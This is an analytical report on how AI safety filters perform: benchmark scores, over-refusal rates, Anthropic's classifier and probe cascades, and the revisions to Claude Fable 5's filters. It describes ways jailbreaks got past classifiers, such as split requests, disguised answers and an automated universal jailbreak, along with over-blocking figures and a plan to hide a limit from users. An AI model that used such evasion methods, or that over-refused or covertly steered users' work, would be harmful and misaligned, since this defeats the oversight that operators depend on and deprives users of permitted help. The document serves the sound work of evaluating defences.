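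Benchmark scores vary much more for image guards than for text guards. Lin and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4 on eight sets of queries that combine images with text. Its F1 averaged 47%, ranging from 13% on VLSBench to 78% on FigStep. FigStep presents harmful instructions as written words inside a picture. In VLSBench, the text gives no hint of what is dangerous about the picture, so the low score suggests that the guard relies heavily on words. LlavaGuard, which was designed for images, scored higher on VLSBench (64%) than on FigStep (22%).

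UnsafeBench is the closest of the eight sets to a test of output filters because it includes AI-generated images. LlavaGuard had the highest F1 score on it, at only 58%. False-positive rates on ordinary pictures and questions were low, averaging 0.5% for Llama Guard 4 and 1% for LlavaGuard.

A good score on one of these sets may not carry over to a service with different rules. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that developers usually train and test an image guard under the same fixed policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) therefore includes cases where changing the policy reverses the correct answer for the same image.

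*Omni-UBench* (2026), which covers several kinds of media, scores safety separately from usefulness and reliability because a filter can get a high safety score by blocking indiscriminately. OmniGuard-7B had the highest overall score of the specialized guards, 86.0, but its safety score was only 67.1, compared with 87.2 for the general-purpose model Qwen3-Omni-30B.

### One filter, very different scores

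Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, compared 16 systems on nine test sets. They built one of these sets, ExpGuardTest, from 2,275 finance, medical and legal items full of technical terms. These are some of the F1 scores for prompts, in percent:

| Filter | ToxicChat | OpenAI's 2022 set | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | ExpGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 25.4 | 79.0 | 9.6 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
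| Azure content filter | 57.6 | 80.6 | 5.3 | 31.7 | 14.1 |
| ShieldGemma | 67.0 | 79.2 | 59.8 | 51.4 | 17.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 53.7 | 79.1 | 98.9 | 77.0 | 71.1 |
| WildGuard | 70.7 | 72.0 | 98.7 | 88.7 | 84.4 |
| ExpGuard | 74.7 | 77.3 | 99.2 | 86.1 | 93.3 |

Llama Guard 3's F1 score ranges from mediocre to almost perfect depending on the benchmark, partly because the benchmarks contain different shares of harmful items. The HarmBench prompts are all harmful, so precision is automatically 100%, and a filter that flagged everything would get a perfect F1. ToxicChat consists of real questions to a chatbot, and only a small share of them are toxic, so false positives lower F1 much more there.

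The columns also differ in what counts as harmful. On OpenAI's own set, the first four filters score within two points of each other. On ExpGuardTest, the OpenAI endpoint scores almost zero, but many of the harms in that set, such as unqualified professional advice, aren't among its categories. The endpoint is a poor choice for a bank that wants to stop such advice, but its score here is weak evidence of how well it detects hate or threats.

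ExpGuard's lead on ExpGuardTest should also be discounted somewhat, because Choi and colleagues used the same process to make the test set and part of the guard's training data. When they left the specialized data out of training, F1 fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, barely above WildGuard's score.

GPT-4o generated the specialized prompts, and three other language models each assigned every prompt a harm category or marked it harmless. Prompts were discarded if no two models chose the same category, which removed 4.8% of the generated samples. This makes the labels more consistent but also removes some of the borderline cases where filters have the most trouble. Several researchers on the project who had worked in banking checked the finance labels and mostly agreed with them. No outside experts checked the medical or legal labels.

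Some of the labels in the dataset are debatable. For example, a question about how to make a risk-free profit by placing bets with several bookmakers is marked harmful, although according to the accompanying explanation this "isn't always illegal".

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

XSTest and OR-Bench measure how often a system refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest by hand. It has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It also has 200 unsafe prompts, because a filter that blocked nothing would have no false positives. Justin Cui and colleagues made OR-Bench by having language models rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that keep some of the alarming vocabulary. It contains 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000.

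Researchers designed both sets to test refusals by chatbots, but they work for filters too. Lin and colleagues measured the share of harmless queries that several filters flagged, in percent. They also used Alpaca, a set of instructions mostly written by a language model, and WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations:

| Filter | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
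| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 12.9 | 7.7 | 0.4 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 10.5 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 10.0 |
| WildGuard | 1.1 | 8.6 | 0.6 | 5.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 10.3 |
| PGuard (six versions) | 10.1–17.8 | 2.2–17.7 | 0.2–0.6 | 7.0–9.6 |

False-positive rates on XSTest and OR-Bench should normally be higher than on ordinary traffic, because their prompts are meant to be confusing. Suppose that 1% of a service's harmless traffic resembles OR-Bench, and that a filter flags 10% of those requests and 0.1% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is about 0.2%. Every filter in the table has a rate below 1% on Alpaca, which fits this pattern.

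Averaged over Alpaca and WildChat, the six versions of PGuard intercepted 3.7% to 5.1% of queries and 2.3% to 2.8% of responses. Lin and colleagues call this traffic benign but don't explain how they confirmed that the WildChat conversations, which account for almost all of the interceptions, were harmless. Choi and colleagues drew both harmful and harmless training prompts from WildChat, so some of the interceptions may well have been correct. The query rates also give equal weight to two very different collections, so they don't estimate what share of queries a running service would block.

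The two over-blocking benchmarks rank filters differently. WildGuard does well on XSTest and worse on OR-Bench, while YuFeng-XGuard, another guard from Alibaba, does the reverse. Scores also depend on which OR-Bench prompts are used. Figures in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) imply that WildGuard blocked 78 of 100 prompts from the hard subset but 13 of 100 ordinary ones. For Llama Guard 3, the numbers were 10 and 1. An OR-Bench score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester names the subset.

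Filters flag the answers to these prompts far less often than the prompts themselves. Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged 12.9% of the safe XSTest queries but 1.8% of the responses, and WildGuard flagged 8.6% of the OR-Bench prompts but 0.2% of the responses. A prompt about killing a process might look ambiguous, but an answer full of computer commands usually makes the meaning clear. An operator that can wait for the output may therefore avoid many false positives by checking it instead of the prompt.

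### How much of the safety comes from the filter

Researchers who test a filter in front of a chatbot often report how many harmful requests the whole system blocked. That count includes many requests the chatbot would have refused without the filter.

Zhang and colleagues count the filter's blocks separately from the main model's refusals. When their filter blocks a request, it returns a fixed message, and the main model never receives the request. They count blocks by searching the stored responses for that exact message, then use an AI judge to count the model's refusals among the remaining responses. The filter's share of rejections is the number of blocks divided by the total number of blocks and refusals.

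They put WildGuard in front of two open-weight models and ran 100 harmful requests in each test. The share depended almost entirely on what the filter could read:

| What the filter received | Filter blocks | Model refusals | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a neutral text, with the request inside an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| A disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
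| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The case in the last row can't occur in a real service, because an operator never sees the plain request behind a disguised one. It can occur in a study if the test software passes the original prompt to the filter by mistake. Zhang and colleagues found several testing programs whose data format makes this mistake easy, but they didn't find a published score that it had inflated.

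Even the 41% to 45% may overstate the filter's effect on safety, since the model might have refused some of the blocked requests itself. Measuring the effect requires running the same requests without the filter. In that comparison, WildGuard reduced the share of successful attacks by 9 to 20 percentage points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. When the filter received the original requests, the apparent reduction was 38 to 59 points.

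Interpreting any of these numbers requires results on benign inputs. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 blocked none of 100 harmful requests presented as images and none of 200 harmless ones, because both filters accept only text and never received the images. Changing their thresholds would not have helped. A guard that could read images blocked 99 of the 100 harmful requests.

Another defense in the study had the best safety result on Google's Gemini models, but it refused 74% to 100% of comparable harmless requests. A test with only harmful prompts would not have revealed this problem.

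A filter can also respond to the form of an attack instead of its content. In tests by Choi and colleagues, some guards detected harmful requests more often after the researchers applied a jailbreak technique to them. The guards probably failed to interpret the technical requests but detected the strange formatting. Such a filter could score well against published jailbreaks and still miss the same requests written in plain professional language.

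### Labels, leaks and languages

A benchmark counts an error whenever the filter disagrees with the label, even if the label is wrong. The start-up behind *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviewed the harmful items its filter had apparently missed and concluded that most were mislabeled. The company applied its own rules and had an interest in the outcome, so this is weak evidence about how many labels are wrong. *CourtGuard* (2026), which also relabels samples from several benchmarks, describes a more general problem. Definitions of harm differ between datasets, and the labels cover the prompt alone in some and the prompt and answer together in others.

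In the tests by Lin and colleagues, Qwen3Guard-Gen had an F1 of 95% on the biology part of SOSBench and 9% on the biology part of WMDP. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could contribute to weapons, and its creators removed the most sensitive material before publishing it. An operator may want its filter to allow virology quiz questions, but allowing them counts as a miss on WMDP.

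Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is meant to handle such differences. An operator can treat controversial content as unsafe, for a strict policy, or as safe, for a loose one. The averages in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) use whichever setting scores better on each benchmark, and *Exstill* (2026) scores guards in the same "best mode". An operator has to choose a setting without knowing the right answers, so it would usually get somewhat worse results.

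Filters also tend to do best on tests made by their own developers. In the ExpGuard comparison, WildGuard leads on WildGuardTest, and BeaverDam, a guard trained on the BeaverTails dataset, leads on the BeaverTails test. A guard trained on the same kinds of prompts, labeled under the same rules, would have an advantage even on entirely new items, so this pattern doesn't prove that test items leaked into the training data. Hu reports results separately for guards whose training data overlaps with a benchmark, so readers can at least see which results may be affected.

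Small differences can also be due to chance. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports how much F1 changed when researchers repeated the same test. ShieldGemma's standard deviation was between 5 and 12 points, depending on the dataset, so a three-point lead over it in a single run would mean very little. WildGuard varied by less than 1 point on five of the seven datasets.

English results may not hold in other languages. In Lin and colleagues' tests, WildGuard had an F1 of 87% on its own English prompts, but 73% on a set covering 17 languages and 59% on another covering 12. Qwen3Guard-Gen, which Alibaba trained on many languages, got 87% and 88% on those two multilingual sets. Safety-Flag and ExpGuardTest are entirely in English. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but with general-knowledge questions, so the results don't show how well it classifies content in those languages.

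The share of harmful items in a test can change which filter scores best. In Hu's data, OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-32B flagged 19% and missed 9%. If half of all items are harmful, OLMo is wrong 32% of the time and Qwen 14%. If only 5% are harmful, OLMo is wrong 12% of the time and Qwen 18%, while a filter that never flagged anything would be wrong 5% of the time.

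A filter's F1 score depends heavily on what share of requests are harmful. HaloGuard's smaller version has an average false-positive rate of 4.3% and recall of 90.5% on seven benchmarks. At those rates, its F1 would be 93% if half the requests were harmful. If 1 in 1,000 were harmful, precision would be about 2% and F1 about 4%. Ordinary requests are mostly easier to classify than benchmark prompts, so the false-positive rate in real use might be much lower, but an operator would have to measure it on its own traffic.

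## Developers' experiments with layered classifiers

A developer can run a filter on its own traffic, then switch the filter off to see what the main model would have done alone. Anthropic has published the fullest account of such experiments, covering two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

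### From written rules to trained classifiers

The "constitution" is a list of topics in plain language, some prohibited and some permitted. In the version for chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals is on the prohibited list and high-school chemistry is on the permitted one. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how Anthropic's researchers turn the list into training data:

1. A language model trained to comply with any request writes questions on every topic, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
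2. A second model removes refusals that slipped in by accident.
3. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The researchers add a pool of ordinary requests and answers from contractors.

Adding data from the permitted list improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%. When false positives are capped, a classifier that rarely flags school chemistry as weapons work can run at a lower threshold, where it catches more attacks.

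The first system had two classifiers, both fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and predicts the next word of a verdict. The output classifier has to work while the answer is streaming, so after each token it estimates the probability p_t that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. Its training minimizes

loss = λ × L_text + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t)

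Here y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −log p_t when y is 1 and −log(1 − p_t) when y is 0, so confident mistakes increase it the most. L_text is the ordinary error in predicting the next token, and λ is its weight. During training, the researchers gradually replaced p_t with the highest probability so far, because once a live service stops an answer, it can't undo that.

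An output classifier can correctly flag an answer but stop it too late. To check for this, the researchers cut off each blocked answer where the classifier flagged it and had a language model judge the text up to that point. In 117 of about 10,000 attacks, the user would already have received harmful information.

### The first system in 2025

In automated tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The prompts used many styles of attack, but all were variations on ten questions about chemical weapons.

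Anthropic estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, based on its price list and the length of 1,000 real exchanges. These averaged 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output, so about 97% of the tokens the classifiers processed were in the prompt. The overhead could be quite different for a service with short prompts and long answers.

In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, with the classifiers added. Anthropic's announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers* described this rise as not statistically significant. The number of conversations Claude refuses without the classifiers also varies by chance. Suppose Claude alone refused 2% of conversations, or 100, and Claude with the classifiers refused 119. For two separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference is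 about 15, so the gap would have to be about 29 conversations to be significant at the usual 95% level. A gap of 19 would be significant only if Claude alone refused less than about 0.8% of conversations.

That calculation ignores some information, though. If both systems ran on the same conversations and the classifiers only added blocks, then 19 conversations changed from answered to refused. It's still uncertain how well the sample represents other traffic, and the Wilson interval for 19 in 5,000 is 0.24% to 0.59%. I wouldn't take "not significant" to mean "no increase".

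Refusals and blocks were more common for chemistry. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from the WildChat collection, Claude alone refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, but only 1.5% of those in MMLU, an easier exam.

### Judging the request and the answer together

Further testing at Anthropic exposed two weaknesses in the first design. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless separately. Others got the model to disguise its answer, which made the harm difficult to detect for an output classifier without access to the request. Such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

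*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, replaces the two classifiers with one that judges the whole exchange. This exchange classifier first checks the prompt, then rechecks the growing answer together with the prompt as the model writes. It cost 50% more to run than the older design, so the researchers went on to build two cheaper systems:

| System | Relative compute cost | Refusals on production traffic | Serious vulnerabilities found | Test queries |
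|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe (final system) | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

### Reading the model's activations

The final system starts with a linear probe, a very small classifier that uses the activations Claude has already computed while writing. For each token t, the probe calculates

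z_t = w · a_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

The list a_t contains the activations from all the model's layers, w is a list of learned weights, and b is a constant. The score z_t is a logit, so a score of zero corresponds to a probability of 50%.

A single odd token could raise the score, so the researchers averaged the logits over 16 tokens during training. In operation, the system uses a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

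Training a probe for streaming is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange. Two exchanges may have the same harmless opening even though only one becomes harmful, and ordinary training would push the probe toward 50% on that opening. Anthropic's researchers instead weighted the error at each token in proportion to e raised to the averaged logit. Low-scoring tokens then add very little to the total error, so the probe can give the opening a low score with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

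For a mid-sized open model, the researchers estimated that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model.

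On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the newer probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless science requests. Combining the two worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers, probably because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with the classifier's. The researchers chose the best weighting on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

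In the final system, an exchange goes to the Haiku-based classifier only if the probe's score exceeds a threshold. The system then combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the probe's logit is 2 (a probability of 88%) and the classifier's is −4 (about 2%). The combined logit is −0.7 (33%). At a threshold of 50%, the exchange would go through, even though the probe alone would have blocked it.

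### What a cascade costs

If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first stage escalates a share s of exchanges, the average cost is

C = c₁ + s × c₂

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much per exchange as the second (c₁ ≈ c₂/3) and escalated about 10% of exchanges (s ≈ 0.10). The average cost per exchange was therefore about 0.43 × c₂. The first stage accounted for 77% of that, so making it cheaper was the obvious way to save money. A probe used as the first stage costs almost nothing to run. It escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, which reduced the average cost to about 0.055 × c₂, an eighth of the earlier figure.

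The earlier cascade itself used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, partly because of newer models and more efficient software. Multiplying the two reductions gives the 40-fold reduction that Anthropic reports. That figure is relative to the exchange classifier, which used the most compute of the systems compared. Against the older pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

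The formula assumes that all exchanges are equally long. If the probe mostly escalates long ones, the cascade will use more compute than the formula predicts. A cascade also misses any attack that its first stage doesn't escalate, so the first stage's threshold has to be low. For the earlier cascade, the researchers set this threshold to escalate the vast majority of known attacks.

### Comparing the refusal rates

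Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. It used a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without controlling what users receive. The company describes the result as an 87% drop from the first system's rate of 0.38%.

The 0.38% and 0.05% figures measure different things. The 0.38% was originally an increase over the refusals Claude made by itself, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* quotes it as "a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic", as if it were a total. Anthropic's web summary correctly calls it an increase but still compares it with the new system's 0.05%, which is a total. That total includes flagged exchanges that Claude would have refused by itself, and an increase excludes them, so this particular mismatch makes the new system look slightly worse than it is.

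More importantly, the 0.38% is a share of conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of individual queries, and the older classifiers covered only chemical weapons. With rules for all four kinds of weapons, the same method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic. But when Anthropic rebuilt the older design for its 2026 comparison, the refusal rate was only 0.073%. Refusals therefore fell by 97% if the starting point is 1.74%, 87% if it is 0.38%, or 32% if it is 0.073%.

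The 32% figure is the fairest comparison of the designs, though the systems ran at different times. Both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one, but Anthropic accepted a few more refusals in return for a much lower cost.

### Testing with paid attackers

Automated tests mostly repeat known attacks, so developers also pay people to invent new ones. Anthropic gave participants eight weapons questions that the guarded model should not answer, and offered up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that worked on all eight. A language model graded the answers against a list of expected details. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half as many points as one from a model without safeguards. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability".

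Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak.

This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is harder to break than its predecessors. At the old pair of classifiers' rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the first cascade's rate, the expected number was only 1.7. If every hour of testing is equally likely to produce a universal jailbreak, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one per 580 hours, and a determined group could easily spend that long.

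The participants may also be less skilled than the attackers who matter most. None of them found a universal jailbreak for the earlier cascade, but experts working outside the bounty program did, with considerable effort and automated tools. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a series of research digests, later described a fully automated universal jailbreak of Constitutional Classifiers that required no feedback except whether each attempt was blocked.

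In the original bounty program for the first generation of classifiers, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. However, the prototype they attacked refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then opened a public demo in February 2025. The demo withstood attacks for five days, but by the end of the seventh, four participants had passed all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

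Grading is another weak point. The most successful participants in the original program mainly exploited the scoring, by asking vaguer questions or getting very long answers that earned points without being very useful. Such grading errors make the system look weaker than it is. Participants also received feedback on their answers that a real attacker wouldn't get, and the demo left out defenses such as updating the classifiers after a successful attack.

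A developer is best placed to compare its own designs, because it can keep the questions and grading fixed, change one component and measure the effect on real traffic. It also finds faults that a test of the classifier alone would miss. One apparent jailbreak in the original program turned out to be a software bug that let up to 128 tokens through after a flag. But the developer also chooses the questions, the definition of success and the baseline, and outsiders can't check its traffic figures. Independent testers can at least try different attacks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), US and UK government institutes had access to the company's systems at several stages of development.

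### Probes at Google, OpenAI and Reflection AI

Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds. The system allows a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. It sends only prompts with scores in between to a language model, whose classification is final. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, a high probe score always leads to a second check.

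Kramár and colleagues found that using a probe for most prompts and sending 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either alone, though the error bars were wide. Probes trained on short prompts had trouble with long ones, partly because averaging across tokens dilutes a brief harmful passage, and using the highest-scoring token instead helped. Nothing they tried was much help against attackers who adapt to the defense.

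OpenAI's researchers have worked on probes since at least 2025, when Tillman and Mossing's *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* explored ways to improve on simple linear probes. OpenAI's two-step scan first checks for sensitive topics, while Anthropic's probe checks for signs of an attack.

The most detailed recent figures come from Reflection AI, the developer of Beam. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that keeps a running memory of the conversation. They labeled individual passages instead of whole sessions so that the probe would learn where the harm occurs. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless test sessions. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless sessions,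 it caught only 65% of harmful passages.

The harmless test sessions were deliberately difficult. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. Another language model labeled the test passages, and Alfano and colleagues left out those it couldn't classify clearly. This probably makes the results look better than they would be on real traffic.

They also replayed successful attacks on Beam that an automated attacker had recorded earlier. The estimated share of attempts that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had never faced the probe, so it could not have adapted to it. Even so, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 kinds of prohibited behavior.

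Reflection AI measured how much the probe slowed the model on running hardware. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe cut output by 4.8% when it shared the model's four processors, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor reduced the loss to 0.6%, but output per processor was then about 20% lower than without the probe.

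## Error rates in running services

The 0.05% refusal rate for Constitutional Classifiers++ is a share of queries, and the system covers only weapons topics. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with much broader filters, and its main published figure for them is a share of sessions. Anthropic has revised those filters several times since, usually with a short public explanation, so readers can follow how the errors changed.

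### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Fable 5 came out on June 9 together with Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted for vetted organizations. Fable's classifiers flagged requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model), and these requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the flagged requests would be harmless.

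Anthropic chose to accept those errors. It launched the model with almost every biology query blocked. In cybersecurity, it used a "safety margin", in which the filter also flags requests that are probably benign so that it misses fewer dangerous ones. This margin was much larger than for any earlier Claude model. Under the cost rule, such a low threshold is appropriate when a miss is far worse than a wrongful block.

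Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, studying for a certificate | Allow |

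The third row makes false positives hard to count, because the safety margin may be intended to block even harmless requests, such as an engineer's request to scan a public server.

The 5% figure is a flag rate, so it includes correct flags as well as mistakes. If a session had 20 exchanges and flags were independent, flagging 5% of sessions would mean flagging about 0.26% of exchanges. Flags tend to cluster, so the real share was probably higher. A single flag can also affect the rest of a conversation. In Anthropic's apps, the model picker stays on Opus after a switch, and a user who switches back may trigger the filter again because the original request is still in the conversation.

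The launch evidence on misses came from attack tests. With the fallback turned off, so that the filters blocked requests outright, Fable made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks, though nobody was trying to evade the filters. An outside partner found that Fable complied with no harmful single-turn requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, which by the rule of three is compatible with a rate as high as about one every 330 hours. The UK AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief testing window.

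### Hidden limits on AI development

Anthropic at first hid from users its limit on help with frontier AI development. The company's *System Card* for Fable 5 describes the limit as covering work such as pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and chip design. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes the planned methods as modifying the user's query and steering the model. Within about two days, Anthropic announced the switch to a visible fallback.

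Error rates were part of Anthropic's reason for hiding the limit. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a company statement explaining that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. The company said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and ship it quickly "with very few false positives."

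The argument is plausible because attackers who can't tell when a filter has fired can't easily search for its boundary, so the filter needs less of a safety margin. But with the limit hidden, nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the claim about false positives, whereas users can count visible fallbacks and report the wrong ones. Anthropic would also have lost most of the complaints that help it find its mistakes.

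### The July classifier

On June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. They had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The controls barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

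According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic therefore considered the bypass minor, since it reached only into the safety margin, but still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

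The 99% is recall on one known technique. A developer that has examples of an attack can train directly on them, so high recall on that attack is weak evidence of recall on attacks the developer hasn't seen. Attackers can also retry. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success, although an operator may well notice the failures first. Anthropic adds that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

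The missing number could matter more to most users, because ordinary coding is common. Suppose the service handles a million harmless coding exchanges for every 100 uses of the Amazon technique. If the new classifier raises the false-positive rate by 0.1 percentage points, it adds 1,000 false flags to catch at most 100 more attempts.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Anthropic's safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that they agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no success rate or number of hours spent testing, so this opinion can't be used to estimate recall.

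Some users thought the model had become less intelligent during its absence. paddo (2026) recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside benchmarking company took about a day to find that the model was the same, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### Looser filters in August and September

In early August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. The change mainly helps people with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to Opus 5.

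Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the old filter had become a running joke and that some users' sessions had stopped partway through a task. Even after the update, one person complained that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

A drop in fallbacks could come from a better classifier or from a higher threshold, which would also let more dangerous requests through. The new rules and training data suggest a better classifier. Confirming this would require comparing the old and new versions' recall on the same test set, but Anthropic reports only that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

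Anthropic also changed its description of the 85% reduction. In August, the figure covered all biology-related fallbacks. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If there had been 1,000 fallbacks, 900 on elementary questions and 100 on research, an 85% cut in the total would leave 150. An 85% cut in the elementary ones alone would leave 235, an overall drop of about 77%.

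Fable 5.1, released on September 1, brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic describes it in one place as 60% fewer false positives and in another as about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, its coding tool. The two descriptions are equivalent only if correct and mistaken interventions fell by the same proportion. For example, if 80 of every 100 interventions had been mistakes and the filter eliminated 60 of those, interventions would fall by 60% but false positives by 75%.

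Part of the improvement came from changing the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not to write exploits for them. A request that the old filter correctly flagged in August could therefore be permitted in September, even if the classifier was no more accurate. The baseline for the comparison is also the "previous safeguards on Fable 5". If those included the July classifier, some of the reduction only reverses the extra flags from July.

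Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the new filters produce fewer false positives than the June launch version, but gives no figure. False positives fell even though the company widened the safety margin, which it did because the model is better at hacking. The new filters are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

Biology was once almost completely blocked, but by September it was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, along with distillation and AI development, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. This ranking presumably uses Anthropic's own definition of a false positive, which usually excludes blocked questions from professional virologists. On the same help page, Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates for cybersecurity, even though the model can assist with routine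 tasks.

Anthropic also published one pair of scores that might show how much the filters reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. paddo attributes the 5.1-point gap to cyber safeguards affecting tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If that is right, the filters must have intervened on at least 5.1% of tasks, because diverting a task can cause at most one failure.

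But the gap could be partly due to chance. Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model for a related benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science. With errors of that size, two runs of the same model could easily differ by 5.1 points.

paddo also points out that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. The filter had flagged those exchanges, so they would count as true positives in a table of filter errors, and yet the service still produced something it shouldn't have. With a fallback, recall measures how often the strongest model stays out of a dangerous exchange. The harm that remains depends on what the weaker model can do and on its own safeguards.

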